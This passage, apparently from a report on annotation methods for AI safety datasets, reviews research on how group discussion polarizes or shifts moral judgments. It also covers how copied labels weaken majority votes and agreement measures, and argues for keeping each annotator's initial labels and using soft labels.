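Reports on deliberative polls also use "depolarization" to mean different things. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, Fishkin says that 175 voters who met for a weekend "consistently depolarized". Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 41% to 69% among Democrats and from 9% to 30% among Republicans. Both parties moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew from 32 to 39 percentage points. With so few people, that seven-point increase could easily be chance, but the result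 is still hard to describe as two camps coming together. Support for giving Taiwan military help if China invaded rose from 35% to 69%, going from a minority to a majority and ending slightly further from an even split.

Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, which found about as many reports that deliberation increased polarization as reports that it decreased it. Inconsistent definitions probably explain some of this disagreement, but the studies also differ in group composition. The Colorado groups were like-minded, while the deliberative polls used random samples of the public. Navajas and colleagues studied groups drawn from a conference audience without regard to their opinions, and these groups also polarized and depolarized about equally often.

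Luskin and colleagues point out that deliberative polls, besides mixing their groups, also avoid collective decisions, discourage people from announcing which policy they favor, and provide balanced information. Because the polls combine all these features, their results cannot show which ones prevent polarization. An annotation project that mixes its groups but requires them to agree on one label copies only part of the method.

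### Recruiting annotators

When annotators recruited from one side of a dispute discuss an item, their labels are likely to become more extreme as well as more uniform. Suppose the public is evenly divided over a type of reply and would rate its harmfulness at 5 on average. A project hires three annotators from the stricter side, and they rate a reply of this type 6, 7 and 8. Their average of 7 is already two points too high as an estimate of public opinion because of how they were recruited. After discussing the reply, they rate it 8, 8 and 9. The error has grown to 3.3 points, but their closer agreement makes the label look more trustworthy.

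Random assignment helps less in annotation because the groups are small. The groups that Luskin and colleagues studied had about 15 members, whereas a labeling project might use groups of three or five. The table shows how often everyone in a randomly formed group would lean the same way, for different divisions of opinion among the annotators.

| Division of opinion | Groups of 3 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
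|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50% | 25% | 6% | less than 0.1% |
| 70% to 30% | 37% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 90% to 10% | 73% | 59% | 21% |

If annotators split 70 to 30 on an issue, more than a third of randomly formed groups of three will contain only one side. Those groups have the same conditions for polarization as if the project had deliberately recruited like-minded people.

A project can avoid this by collecting initial labels and then forming groups that include both sides. Initial labels are a better basis for grouping than age, sex or political party, which only loosely predict a person's view of a particular reply. Including more than one person from the smaller side also helps, because Vinokur and Burnstein's result comes from camps of similar size, and a lone dissenter faces the same pressure to conform as Asch's participants.

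Deliberately mixed groups can overrepresent minority views. If 90% of annotators consider a reply harmful, a group with equal numbers from each side gives the other 10% far more influence than their share, so its final average is a poor guide to what annotators in general think. Such groups are better for finding arguments and unclear rules than for estimating how many people consider a reply harmful. A project can make that estimate from the initial labels.

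Where it is hard to recruit annotators from both sides, the project could give annotators a written list of the best arguments for each label before they talk. Persuasive arguments theory predicts that this would reduce polarization, because a one-sided group would have fewer new arguments to pool. The list would do less to counter social comparison, since annotators would still find out that everyone in the group agreed with them.

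## Whether discussion moves moral verdicts in one direction

Group polarization strengthens whatever leaning a group already has, so it can make moral labels stricter or more lenient. Some psychologists think discussion also pushes moral verdicts in a fixed direction, making groups more willing than their members are alone to accept harm for a greater benefit. This effect is known as the utilitarian boost.

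Polarization and a utilitarian boost would shift groups that start out opposed to the harm in opposite directions. Suppose four people rate how acceptable it is to kill one patient to save five, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral, and give 2, 2, 3 and 3. Polarization would push their average below 2.5, whereas a utilitarian boost would raise it. If they start at 5, 5, 6 and 6, both effects would raise the average, so results from a study made up mostly of such groups would not show which effect had occurred.

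A shift in a fixed direction would also bias a dataset more than polarization would. Polarization exaggerates strictness on some items and leniency on others, so some of the error cancels out across many items, whereas the errors from a utilitarian boost would add up.

### Verdicts that members did not keep in private

The main evidence comes from the private-group-private experiments by Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami. In every scenario, someone broke a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people, so a higher acceptability rating was always a more utilitarian verdict. In one, a journalist learns that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but keeps quiet because the story would wreck a trade deal that creates 10,000 jobs. Of the 16 scenarios in the first experiment, eight were sacrificial dilemmas from earlier research, and the other eight were closer to everyday life and did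 not require killing anyone.

In the first experiment, the average rating rose from 3.99 in private to 4.25 in the groups. The odds of a higher rating were about 45% greater for a group verdict than for a private one, and the rise occurred whether the person in the story acted or failed to act. The later private ratings showed no such rise, and the data were about 16 times as likely if private ratings had not changed as if they had.

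Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami considered three ways in which talking might change verdicts:

- People might refuse harm in public to seem trustworthy, which would make group verdicts less utilitarian.
- Discussion might improve people's reasoning, which they expected to make verdicts more utilitarian both in the group and in private afterwards.
- Sharing responsibility might relieve the stress of approving a broken rule, so verdicts would be more utilitarian only while the group was together.

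The first experiment's results fit only the third explanation, but the researchers had not included it in the plan they preregistered before collecting data. They therefore tested it in a second experiment, held by video call because of the pandemic. Seventy people in 15 groups judged eight of the scenarios and answered ten questions about their current anxiety after each phase.

The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in the groups and 4.01 in private again. Only the first change was statistically significant. The final private ratings did not differ clearly from either earlier set, so the second experiment does not show that people went back to their original views. The researchers had picked the eight scenarios by the size of their effects in the first experiment, so the result shows that the boost recurs with new people, but not that it extends to other scenarios.

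Anxiety was lower after the group phase than after the first private phase, as the stress explanation predicts. But it was lower still after the second private phase. If calmness made people accept harm, their ratings should have been highest then, but they were not. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami acknowledge that this needs further study. They had no comparison group that answered alone all three times, so people may simply have become less anxious as the dilemmas became familiar.

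The boost could also come from unequal influence. In both experiments, the group's rating was on average below that of its most utilitarian member (4.25 against 4.76 in the first, 4.11 against 4.78 in the second). That member could have produced the whole rise with roughly 40% to 50% of the influence, about twice an equal share, if the others split the rest evenly. Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2021), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, studied 221 people and ten dilemmas and also found that groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less so than their most utilitarian one. The researchers did not ask members again in private.

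### Consequences, norms and reluctance to act

Someone who approves of killing one patient to save five may care a great deal about the outcome, care little about the rule against killing, or prefer doing something to doing nothing. An ordinary sacrificial dilemma cannot separate these motives, because the choice that saves more people also breaks the rule and requires action. In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed the CNI model, which measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a general preference for inaction.

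The model needs four versions of each dilemma. As Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology*, the versions differ in whether an action's benefits outweigh its harms and in whether a moral rule forbids or requires the action. In two versions, for example, a doctor considers giving a patient a dangerous drug without his consent, which a rule forbids. The drug would either end an epidemic or only spare other patients a mild fever. In the other two, the doctor considers giving a dying patient the medicine he needs, which a rule requires. As a result, other patients would either get a mild fever or die.

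The model then treats each answer as a sequence of up to three steps. With probability C, a person goes by the consequences. If she does not, she follows the rule with probability N. If neither settles the matter, she prefers inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. When a rule forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the chance that she approves of it is

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

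The first term covers people who judge by consequences, and the second covers people who judge by neither consequences nor rules and prefer action. The table shows how often a hypothetical group would approve of acting if it started with C at 0.2 and both N and I at 0.5, and then changed in one respect.

| Version of the dilemma | At the start | C rises to 0.4 | N falls to 0.125 | I falls to 0.125 |
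|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule forbids acting, benefits outweigh costs | 40% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Rule forbids acting, costs outweigh benefits | 20% | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| Rule requires acting, benefits outweigh costs | 80% | 85% | 65% | 95% |
| Rule requires acting, costs outweigh benefits | 60% | 45% | 45% | 75% |

The top row is the ordinary sacrificial dilemma. All three changes raise approval there from 40% to 55%, so distinguishing them requires the other rows as well. Some psychologists doubt that concern for consequences and concern for rules are as separate as the model assumes, though its developers have defended it.

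Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) used the model to compare groups with individuals in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*. Groups were more sensitive to consequences, but did not differ from individuals in their sensitivity to norms or their reluctance to act. This counts against the stress explanation, because people who felt less distress about breaking a rule should have given the rule less weight. The results also fit the finding that the boost occurred for failures to act as well as for actions, which suggests that it did not come just from a greater readiness to act.

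The need to give reasons probably does not explain the difference either. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that individuals who think about their reasons before answering give more weight to rules. Groups may give more weight to outcomes because outcomes are easier to discuss, since members can count lives saved but may have little to add once someone has said that killing is wrong. None of these studies tested that idea.

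Greater sensitivity to consequences would make annotators more lenient in some cases and stricter in others. In the table, it lowers approval of a forbidden action that does more harm than good from 20% to 15%. Suppose a policy forbids medical advice, and annotators must decide whether the painkiller reply was acceptable. A group might accept the reply more readily than its members would alone if the user was a worried parent, and less readily if the user had mentioned wanting to hurt himself.

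### A fall in utilitarian verdicts in Japan

Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found a change in the opposite direction. They asked 119 women at a Japanese university about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway train from five people to one. Given five seconds to answer, 52.9% favored pulling the lever. The students then filled in a questionnaire about their reasons and answered again with no time limit, and 43.7% favored it. After about five minutes of discussion in groups of three or four, the share was 37.0%.

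The fixed order could explain all of this. The number of students in favor fell from 63 to 52 before anyone had discussed the case, and then to 44. The questionnaire may have contributed, because seven of its ten statements gave a reason not to pull the lever, such as not wanting to be responsible for victimizing one person, and only three gave a reason to pull it. Students who kept thinking about these statements might have kept changing their minds without any discussion. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that asking the same question repeatedly may have affected the answers. To isolate the effect of discussion, they would have needed a control group that completed the same steps without it.

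In addition, the study recorded what individuals thought after discussion, not a joint group verdict, so it cannot contradict the finding that verdicts become more utilitarian when a group has to agree on one.

Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to unwillingness to take responsibility for a death. At every stage, students who felt this unwillingness more strongly were less likely to favor pulling the lever, whereas a belief in protecting the one person's dignity and rights made little separate difference. This is compatible with the idea that groups make harm easier to approve by letting members share responsibility, since each of these students still had to give her own answer instead of agreeing to a group verdict.

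### Agreement on the least demanding position

*Compromising on Moral Issues* (Germar, 2025) tested the utilitarian boost more directly. In two preregistered studies, participants judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, and then alone again. For each dilemma, they rated how acceptable the utilitarian and deontological options were and how far morality required each one.

Germar found that groups rated both the utilitarian and the deontological option as more acceptable, and both as less required, than members had alone. This is evidence against groups being more utilitarian, since they should then have favored the utilitarian option more and the deontological option less. Germar describes the result as agreement on the least common denominator. A member who thinks that saving five people is a duty and a member who thinks that killing one is forbidden may agree that either choice is permissible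 and neither is required.

Groups also polarized toward their majority opinion, and members' later private judgments changed too. These results come from a conference abstract that gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so they are weaker evidence than a full paper would provide.

They nevertheless suggest another explanation for the boost. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami asked only how acceptable the utilitarian choice was. If their groups also found the opposite choice more acceptable, the ratings would not have shown it. Suppose a group's members rate doing the harm at 4.0 and refusing at 5.0 on average, and the group then rates them at 4.3 and 5.3. The group finds the harm more acceptable than its members did, but it prefers refusal just as strongly.

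This cannot easily explain the findings of Rokosz and colleagues. A general willingness to call actions acceptable would appear in the CNI model as less reluctance to act, and they found no difference in reluctance. The two sets of results still conflict. A study that asked groups about both options in all four versions of a dilemma could help resolve the conflict.

For safety labels, the wording of the question may matter as much as the discussion. A group may be more likely than its members to say that a chatbot is allowed to state the maximum dose, and also more likely to say that it is allowed to refuse. A project that asks only whether the chatbot is allowed to state the dose would conclude that discussion makes annotators permissive. A project that asks whether the chatbot must refuse might conclude the same, because groups may be reluctant to call anything a duty.

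### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in at least four ways that could affect the result. One is the initial majority. If groups mostly follow their majorities, the direction of the overall change depends on which way those majorities lean at the start. In the first experiment by Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, the initial average was almost exactly neutral, so polarization in opposite directions should have roughly canceled out. Polarization alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

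In Japan, most students already opposed pulling the lever by the time they talked, so majority influence would have lowered the share in favor. It probably does not explain the whole fall, because about 41% would still have been in favor if the groups had formed at random and every student had adopted her group's majority view. The actual share was 37.0%, but the difference is only about four people and could be chance.

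The dilemmas also differ. The German scenarios described a decision someone had already made and said that the expected benefit had followed, which may have drawn attention to the outcome. The Japanese students had to imagine standing beside the lever. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* describes research showing that people who say what they would do are more reluctant to act, and less sensitive to norms, than people who judge whether an action is acceptable. The Japanese question, whether one should pull the lever, falls between those two kinds of question.

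Culture is a possible explanation, but these studies cannot test it because none used the same procedure in two countries. Hashimoto and colleagues cite research in which East Asians were more reluctant than Westerners to sacrifice one person, and they suggest that people in Japan worry more about a bad reputation. But that research is about people's judgments before discussion, not how discussion changes them.

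The decision rule may matter most. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found their clearest effect when a group had to agree on a rating, and it faded when people answered separately. A labeling project that requires consensus would record this shift in its final labels, while one that collects separate labels after discussion might record little of it.

### Why private views changed only in some studies

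The delay before the second private rating may explain part of the difference. In the experiment by Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, where private ratings within groups converged, people rated each dilemma again seconds after discussing it. In the first German experiment, people discussed all eight scenarios, which could take up to 24 minutes, before rating them again, with 30 seconds for each rating. By then, some may have forgotten the arguments and repeated their original rating from memory. The delay may also have weakened any wish to stay consistent with the group.

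The studies also looked for different kinds of change. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami tested mainly whether private ratings became more utilitarian on average, which would miss opposite changes in different groups. Germar's groups moved toward their own majorities, so private changes toward the majority could have gone in different directions in different groups.

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found no link between a group's initial majority and its members' later private ratings. This result is hard to interpret unless the analysis took each person's own first rating into account. Hidden changes toward the majority would seem to produce a link, but so would people who never changed their minds, because their first and second ratings would be similar.

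A clearer test would measure how far each member's private rating moved toward the rating the group had agreed on, and compare this with changes in ratings of scenarios the group had not discussed. This would detect lasting influence in either direction.

### Language models in pairs and threes

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in language models. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ, all of which are now old. Each model rated dilemmas alone on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed a dilemma for six rounds and were instructed to work toward a shared judgment. Each copy then gave a separate final rating, with the discussion still available to it.

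The groups were more utilitarian on personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly. In one example from the researchers' conference poster, a doctor considers poisoning a patient who plans to infect others with a deadly disease. Discussion made no detectable difference on impersonal dilemmas, such as a version in which the doctor presses a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life.

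On personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9 overall, 2.1 in pairs and 1.7 in threes. Gemma 3 changed the most, with odds about five times as high in groups. GPT-4.1 changed the least, with odds about 1.8 times as high, and showed no clear effect in pairs. These figures are larger than the 45% increase in the first human experiment, but the dilemmas were different. The results provide a lot of evidence about these six models but little about models in general, because copies of one model are not independent participants.

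Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues looked for causes using dilemmas from the CNI model and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separates equal concern for everyone from willingness to harm someone for a good end. Rokosz and colleagues had found that human groups differed from individuals only in their sensitivity to consequences, but the language models differed from one another. Llama 3.3 groups favored the greater good even when that meant breaking a rule, whereas Gemma 3 groups became more utilitarian only when the action broke no rules. Qwen3 and QwQ groups became more willing to act when acting did more good. GPT-4.1 groups gave more weight to outcomes and to impartial concern for everyone, and Qwen2.5 groups hardly changed outside personal dilemmas.

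These profiles are less certain than the boost itself. An earlier version of the paper describes GPT-4.1 as more ready to break rules when the gain is large. Its text also reports that groups became more impartial overall, but in its results for individual models, impartiality fell in three and did not change significantly in the other three.

The boost also depended on which models talked to each other. Pairs of different models became less utilitarian, while pairs of models of different sizes became much more so. In another test, the researchers told some models to reason deontologically and others to reason as utilitarians. Mixed pairs became less utilitarian. Pairs of two deontological models became more utilitarian, although polarization would have made them even less so. This shift looks like a push in one direction, but the models may also have followed their instructions less closely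 as the conversation went on and drifted back to their usual verdicts.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues suggest mixing moral viewpoints to undo the utilitarian boost. But their mixed pairs became less utilitarian than they were at the start, so this remedy can introduce the opposite bias. Before letting models confer, a project could have them label a sample of items alone and in groups, then compare the results separately for direct and indirect harm.

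## What is lost when labels are no longer independent

Agreement is weaker evidence when annotators have copied one another. Suppose all five annotators say that the dose in the painkiller reply exceeds the official maximum. Each is right 70% of the time, and the dose was as likely to be too high as not before anyone answered. If they worked alone, each answer multiplies the odds that the dose is too high by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so five answers give odds of about 69 to 1. If four of them copied the first, the odds are only 7 to 3, even though the dataset contains the same five labels.

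### Majorities and copied answers

The same reasoning applies to majority votes. Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *When the crowd gets it wrong*, give the formula behind Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from 1785. If each of n annotators is right with probability q, the chance that a majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of annotators who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If five annotators are each independently right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If all five copy one member, the majority is right only when that member is, which is 70% of the time.

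The formula assumes that one answer is correct, that all annotators are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent. A majority is more accurate than a single annotator only if annotators are right more than half the time. Below that rate, adding annotators makes the majority less accurate.

Most groups fall between full independence and pure copying. Orzechowski and colleagues describe a model by Kao and Couzin in which some members judge for themselves and the rest follow a shared source. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of following the source, and that the source and the independent annotators are each right 70% of the time. The majority in a group of five is then right about 80% of the time, but the majority in a very large crowd is right only 70% of the time. When the source is wrong, 49% of the large crowd answers correctly (70% of the 70% who judge for themselves),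 so the majority is wrong.

Orzechowski and colleagues reproduced this pattern with machine learning models, some trained on separate data and some on the same data. They tried more than a dozen datasets and chose two that suited the demonstration, so their results show that larger groups of models can do worse but don't show how often this happens. The problem could affect projects that use several language models as annotators, because these models often learn from much of the same text.

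### How many independent labels a group is worth

Another formula, common in survey statistics, converts correlated labels into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two annotators' errors on the same item. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from comparing variances. If each rating has variance σ², the average of n independent ratings has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average is only as precise as one from a smaller group of independent annotators.

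| Correlation r | 5 annotators are worth | 50 annotators are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation between annotators' labels is r, the effective number of independent labels never exceeds 1/r, however many annotators a project hires. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand labels are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Having annotators work separately lowers r, but shared misreadings can keep it above zero.

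The formula assumes that every rating has the same variance, that every pair of annotators has the same correlation, and that the project takes a plain average. It also doesn't account for a bias that all annotators share. Most importantly, it compares the labels with independent labels of the same quality, and contact between annotators can change that quality. If five annotators all adopt the average of their initial ratings, the formula counts their identical final ratings as a single label, but that label contains as much information about the average as the five initial ratings did. The project loses only its record of how far apart the annotators were. If they all adopt one member's rating instead, the project also loses what the other four thought.

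For a moral question with no agreed right answer, "right 70% of the time" has no clear meaning, but both formulas can still describe how well a few annotators represent a population. If 70% of the population would call a reply harmful, the majority of five randomly chosen, independent annotators will match the population's majority 83.7% of the time. Their share of "harmful" votes estimates the population's share with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If the correlation between their labels is 0.5, the standard error grows to about 35 points.

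This reading requires random selection from the right population, which annotation projects seldom achieve. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young, and that a few very active workers can supply much of a dataset. Keeping annotators apart doesn't solve either problem.

### Agreement coefficients after contact

Projects often report agreement as evidence of quality. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

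alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose five annotators label ten replies. On five replies, four annotators choose "harmful" and one chooses "acceptable", and on the other five the split is reversed. Two annotators then disagree about a reply 40% of the time, while two labels drawn from the whole dataset differ 51% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.51, or 0.22, which most projects would consider poor.

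The annotators now discuss every reply, and each lone dissenter gives in. Alpha rises to 1, although the ten majority labels have not changed. If the majority was wrong about two replies, those two labels are still wrong, but now unanimous. Alpha would also be 1 if each dissenter had instead persuaded the other four, which would have reversed all ten labels. Alpha measures agreement among annotators, so it cannot show whether discussion made the labels better or worse.

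Polarization can raise alpha even if annotators' ratings get no closer on any single reply. For ratings on a scale, alpha compares the spread of ratings for the same reply with the spread of all ratings in the dataset. If discussion makes high ratings higher and low ratings lower, as it did for the mock juries' severity ratings, the overall spread grows and alpha rises.

Alpha is useful because it suggests whether other annotators with the same instructions would choose the same labels. Only initial labels can support that inference. Final labels show how thoroughly one group converged, and another group might converge on something else. To test whether discussions are reproducible, researchers could have several separate groups discuss the same replies, treat each group's answer as one label, and calculate alpha between groups.

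People who use a dataset may not correct for contact between its annotators. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* compared a consensus in which everyone cited different sources with one in which everyone cited the same source. Most participants found the two about equally persuasive, although a minority gave clearly more weight to the independent consensus. A project that reports agreement measured after discussion should therefore label it that way and report the agreement measured before discussion beside it.

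Fleisig and colleagues list other checks on quality, such as how long annotators take, whether they give consistent answers to related questions, and how they label a few control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. These checks can catch careless work without treating every unusual answer as a mistake.

### Social influence and numerical estimates

The calculations so far assume that contact makes errors more alike without making them smaller. Experiments on factual questions can test this assumption because the researchers know the answers. Many of these experiments concern the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's estimates is often closer to the truth than most individual estimates.

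In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and estimated each answer five times. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. The researchers paid only for accuracy, so the students had no financial reason to conform.

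When students saw others' answers, their estimates converged, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The right answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, so a range built out from the middle had to include about one more person's estimate on each side to capture it. Yet these students became more confident than those who did not see others' answers.

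Lorenz and colleagues interpreted this using the diversity prediction theorem:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

All three terms use squared distances. Suppose the maximum daily dose is 8 tablets, and three annotators guess 5, 8 and 14. Their average is 9, so the collective error is 1. The average individual error is 15, and the diversity (the variance of the guesses) is 14. If everyone now moves to 9, diversity falls to 0 and the average individual error falls to 1, but the collective error stays the same. Losing diversity therefore makes a group's average less accurate only if the average individual error falls by less than diversity does.

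Becker, Brackbill and Centola replied in 2017 with a larger experiment, which Becker (2018) also describes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. In some networks of 40 people, everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one person had far more than the rest. Participants answered three times, and after each of the first two rounds they saw the average answer of their connections. Control groups answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers.

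In the equal networks, the error of the group's average fell by 10% even though the spread of estimates fell by 43%. In control groups, the accuracy of the average did not change significantly. The equal networks seem to have improved because people who were closer to the truth changed their answers less, and so pulled the others toward them. In the networks with a central person, the average did not reliably improve. Its error fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Becker argues that the experiment in Zurich was too small to detect an improvement like the one in the equal networks.

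This is good evidence that contact can improve factual estimates, but it is harder to apply to moral labels because the benefit requires accurate people to be more stubborn than inaccurate ones. On a question with no agreed answer, stubbornness may instead reflect moral conviction or an extreme view, and there is no particular reason to expect a group that moves toward its most stubborn members to end up closer to the population's view.

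Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that unequal influence can help when a few estimates are far too high. One extreme guess can badly distort a plain average, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be the person who made it. When the initial estimates had no such extreme tail, equal influence worked better. A scale from 0 to 10 limits how extreme a rating can be, so this argument for unequal influence barely applies to such ratings. It might apply to judgments without an upper limit, such as damages in dollars.

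Free discussion can also produce information that no member had at the start. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) had 125 groups of four discuss estimation questions in online chatrooms. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a standardized scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of their members' initial answers. Groups did best when they broke the problem into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, a group might judge it to be as tall as a 100-floor building and multiply 100 by the height of a floor. In a second study, groups told to work this way were more accurate than groups told to combine their initial guesses.

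Language models showed a similar pattern in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), where they estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from photographs. Their estimates improved when they saw one another's numbers and improved more when they deliberated.

Annotators could split a moral question into parts too, asking separately who the user is, whether the dose is correct, what the policy forbids and how serious the danger would be. This would probably help with the factual parts, but it is unknown whether it would make the final moral label more representative of anyone's views.

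### Social influence and votes

Most annotation projects ask for a category instead of an estimate, and this makes contact between annotators riskier. Two annotators who give ratings of 4 and 8 can both move to 6, but there is no midpoint between "harmful" and "acceptable", so annotators who choose those labels can agree only if one of them switches.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, argue that votes tend to move toward the initial majority, whether it is right or wrong. People who already agree with most of the group rarely switch, so most of the change comes from the minority. The researchers tested this in 60 trials. In each trial, 20 people answered a factual yes-or-no question, saw the others' answers and answered again.

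The share of correct answers rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 trials where the initial majority was right, and fell by 6.3 points in the 26 where it was wrong. (The remaining trial began with a tie.) Of the 21 initially wrong groups whose vote changed, 17 became more wrong. In one group, a 53% majority for the wrong answer grew to 74%. As in the experiment on estimates, people who were right switched less often (13%) than people who were wrong (21%), but this difference was not enough to stop most wrong majorities from growing.

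Sharing ratings before voting does not necessarily help. Suppose 7 is again the cutoff for "harmful", and the population's average rating for a reply is 6. Five annotators start at 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10. Their average is 7.0, and three of them count as voting "harmful". After discussion, they are at 5, 7, 7, 7 and 8. Their average has fallen to 6.8, closer to the population's, but four of them now vote "harmful". Becker and colleagues prove that this can happen, depending on where the cutoff lies relative to the initial ratings. They recommend that groups that must vote do so independently.

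Contact of this kind does limited damage to the majority label, because it usually doesn't change which label has the majority. It distorts the vote share more. A project that treats 74% agreement as a sign of an easy item would accept a label on which annotators were almost evenly split before the contact.

### The argument for keeping disagreement

Some researchers think that projects should stop trying to remove disagreement from their datasets. Fleisig and colleagues call this the "perspectivist" approach. Its central argument has four premises:

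1. Competent annotators who understand the same instructions can still choose different labels for the same item.
2. Some of these differences are systematic, so the same annotators, or annotators with similar experiences, repeatedly depart from the majority.
3. A single agreed label removes these differences, and nobody can reconstruct them from it.
4. People who use the dataset need this information, for example to find out whose judgments a model has learned.

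The conclusion is that a dataset should keep every annotator's own label.

There is good evidence that competent annotators disagree, even in tasks that seem to have little to do with opinion. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes research on labeling words by their part of speech. Both experts and non-experts disagreed about whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and more detailed guidelines did not settle such cases.

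The evidence for systematic differences is more mixed. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual annotators with the majority using Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. When annotators labeled whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3. In a dataset on whether texts were positive or negative, the average kappa was 0.37 for Black annotators and 0.42 for white annotators. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. Low agreement can also come from careless work, so these figures do not show how many dissenters had a consistent view of their own.

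A single label loses information, since "harmful" could have come from a vote of five to none or three to two. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore recommend releasing each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously. But this does not recover the lost information if the annotators discussed the items before labeling them. Five annotators who all chose "harmful" after a discussion may have been split three to two before it.

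The main reply is that much disagreement is error, and that discussion can remove it. Uma and colleagues cite a dataset about what words such as "it" refer to, in which 64.3% of the items contained disagreement but only about an eighth of the disagreement came from genuine ambiguity. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, discussion made workers more accurate about where people had lived. A project that kept every initial label and treated them all as sincere opinions would train a model on slips of the finger and misread sentences as if they were points of view.

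This is a strong reason to correct errors, but not to delete the initial labels. If an annotator says privately that she changed her label because she had overlooked the user's mention of a child, the project can use the final label alone. If she says that the others outvoted her, it should keep the initial label as her view. Such explanations are imperfect, but nobody could check them without the initial label.

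### Training a model on the distribution of answers

A model can learn from the share of annotators who chose each label, which researchers call a soft label. If three of five annotators call a reply harmful, the soft label is 60% "harmful" and 40% "acceptable", and training pushes the model's predicted probability of "harmful" toward 60%. If the annotators instead agree on the single label "harmful", training pushes that probability toward 100%, just as it would for a reply that everyone considered harmful from the start.

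A dataset with only one label per item can still show how divided people are. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain type of reply harmful, and the dataset contains thousands of such replies, each labeled by one randomly chosen annotator. About 60% of the labels will be "harmful", so the model can learn the right proportion. If groups of five each record their majority's view instead, 68% of the labels will be "harmful", and with groups of 101, about 98% will be. The groups' agreed labels therefore teach the model that people are less divided than they are, even when the groups merely follow their majorities.

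A developer may want to block replies that nearly everyone considers harmful and send contested ones to a human reviewer. A model trained on agreed labels will give both kinds a high probability of harm, so the developer can't separate them by adjusting the cutoff.

Soft labels do not always produce better models. Uma and colleagues compared training methods on several language and image datasets. Where each item had many judgments from good annotators, training on soft labels gave better results than training on single labels, whether they scored a model's top answer against one correct label or compared its probabilities with the annotators' distribution. On other datasets, models trained on both soft and single labels generally gave the correct top answer most often. This is probably because the vote share is a noisy estimate of what people think when annotators are few or careless.

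Vote shares also leave out who disagreed. Suppose ten replies each have four votes for "acceptable" and one for "harmful". The lone vote may have come from a different annotator each time, or from the same one on all ten. If it was the same one, she may have been careless, or she may have noticed that all ten users seemed to be children. A project can investigate this only if it has kept each annotator's labels from before any discussion.

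## How Delphi rounds work and what they do to value judgments

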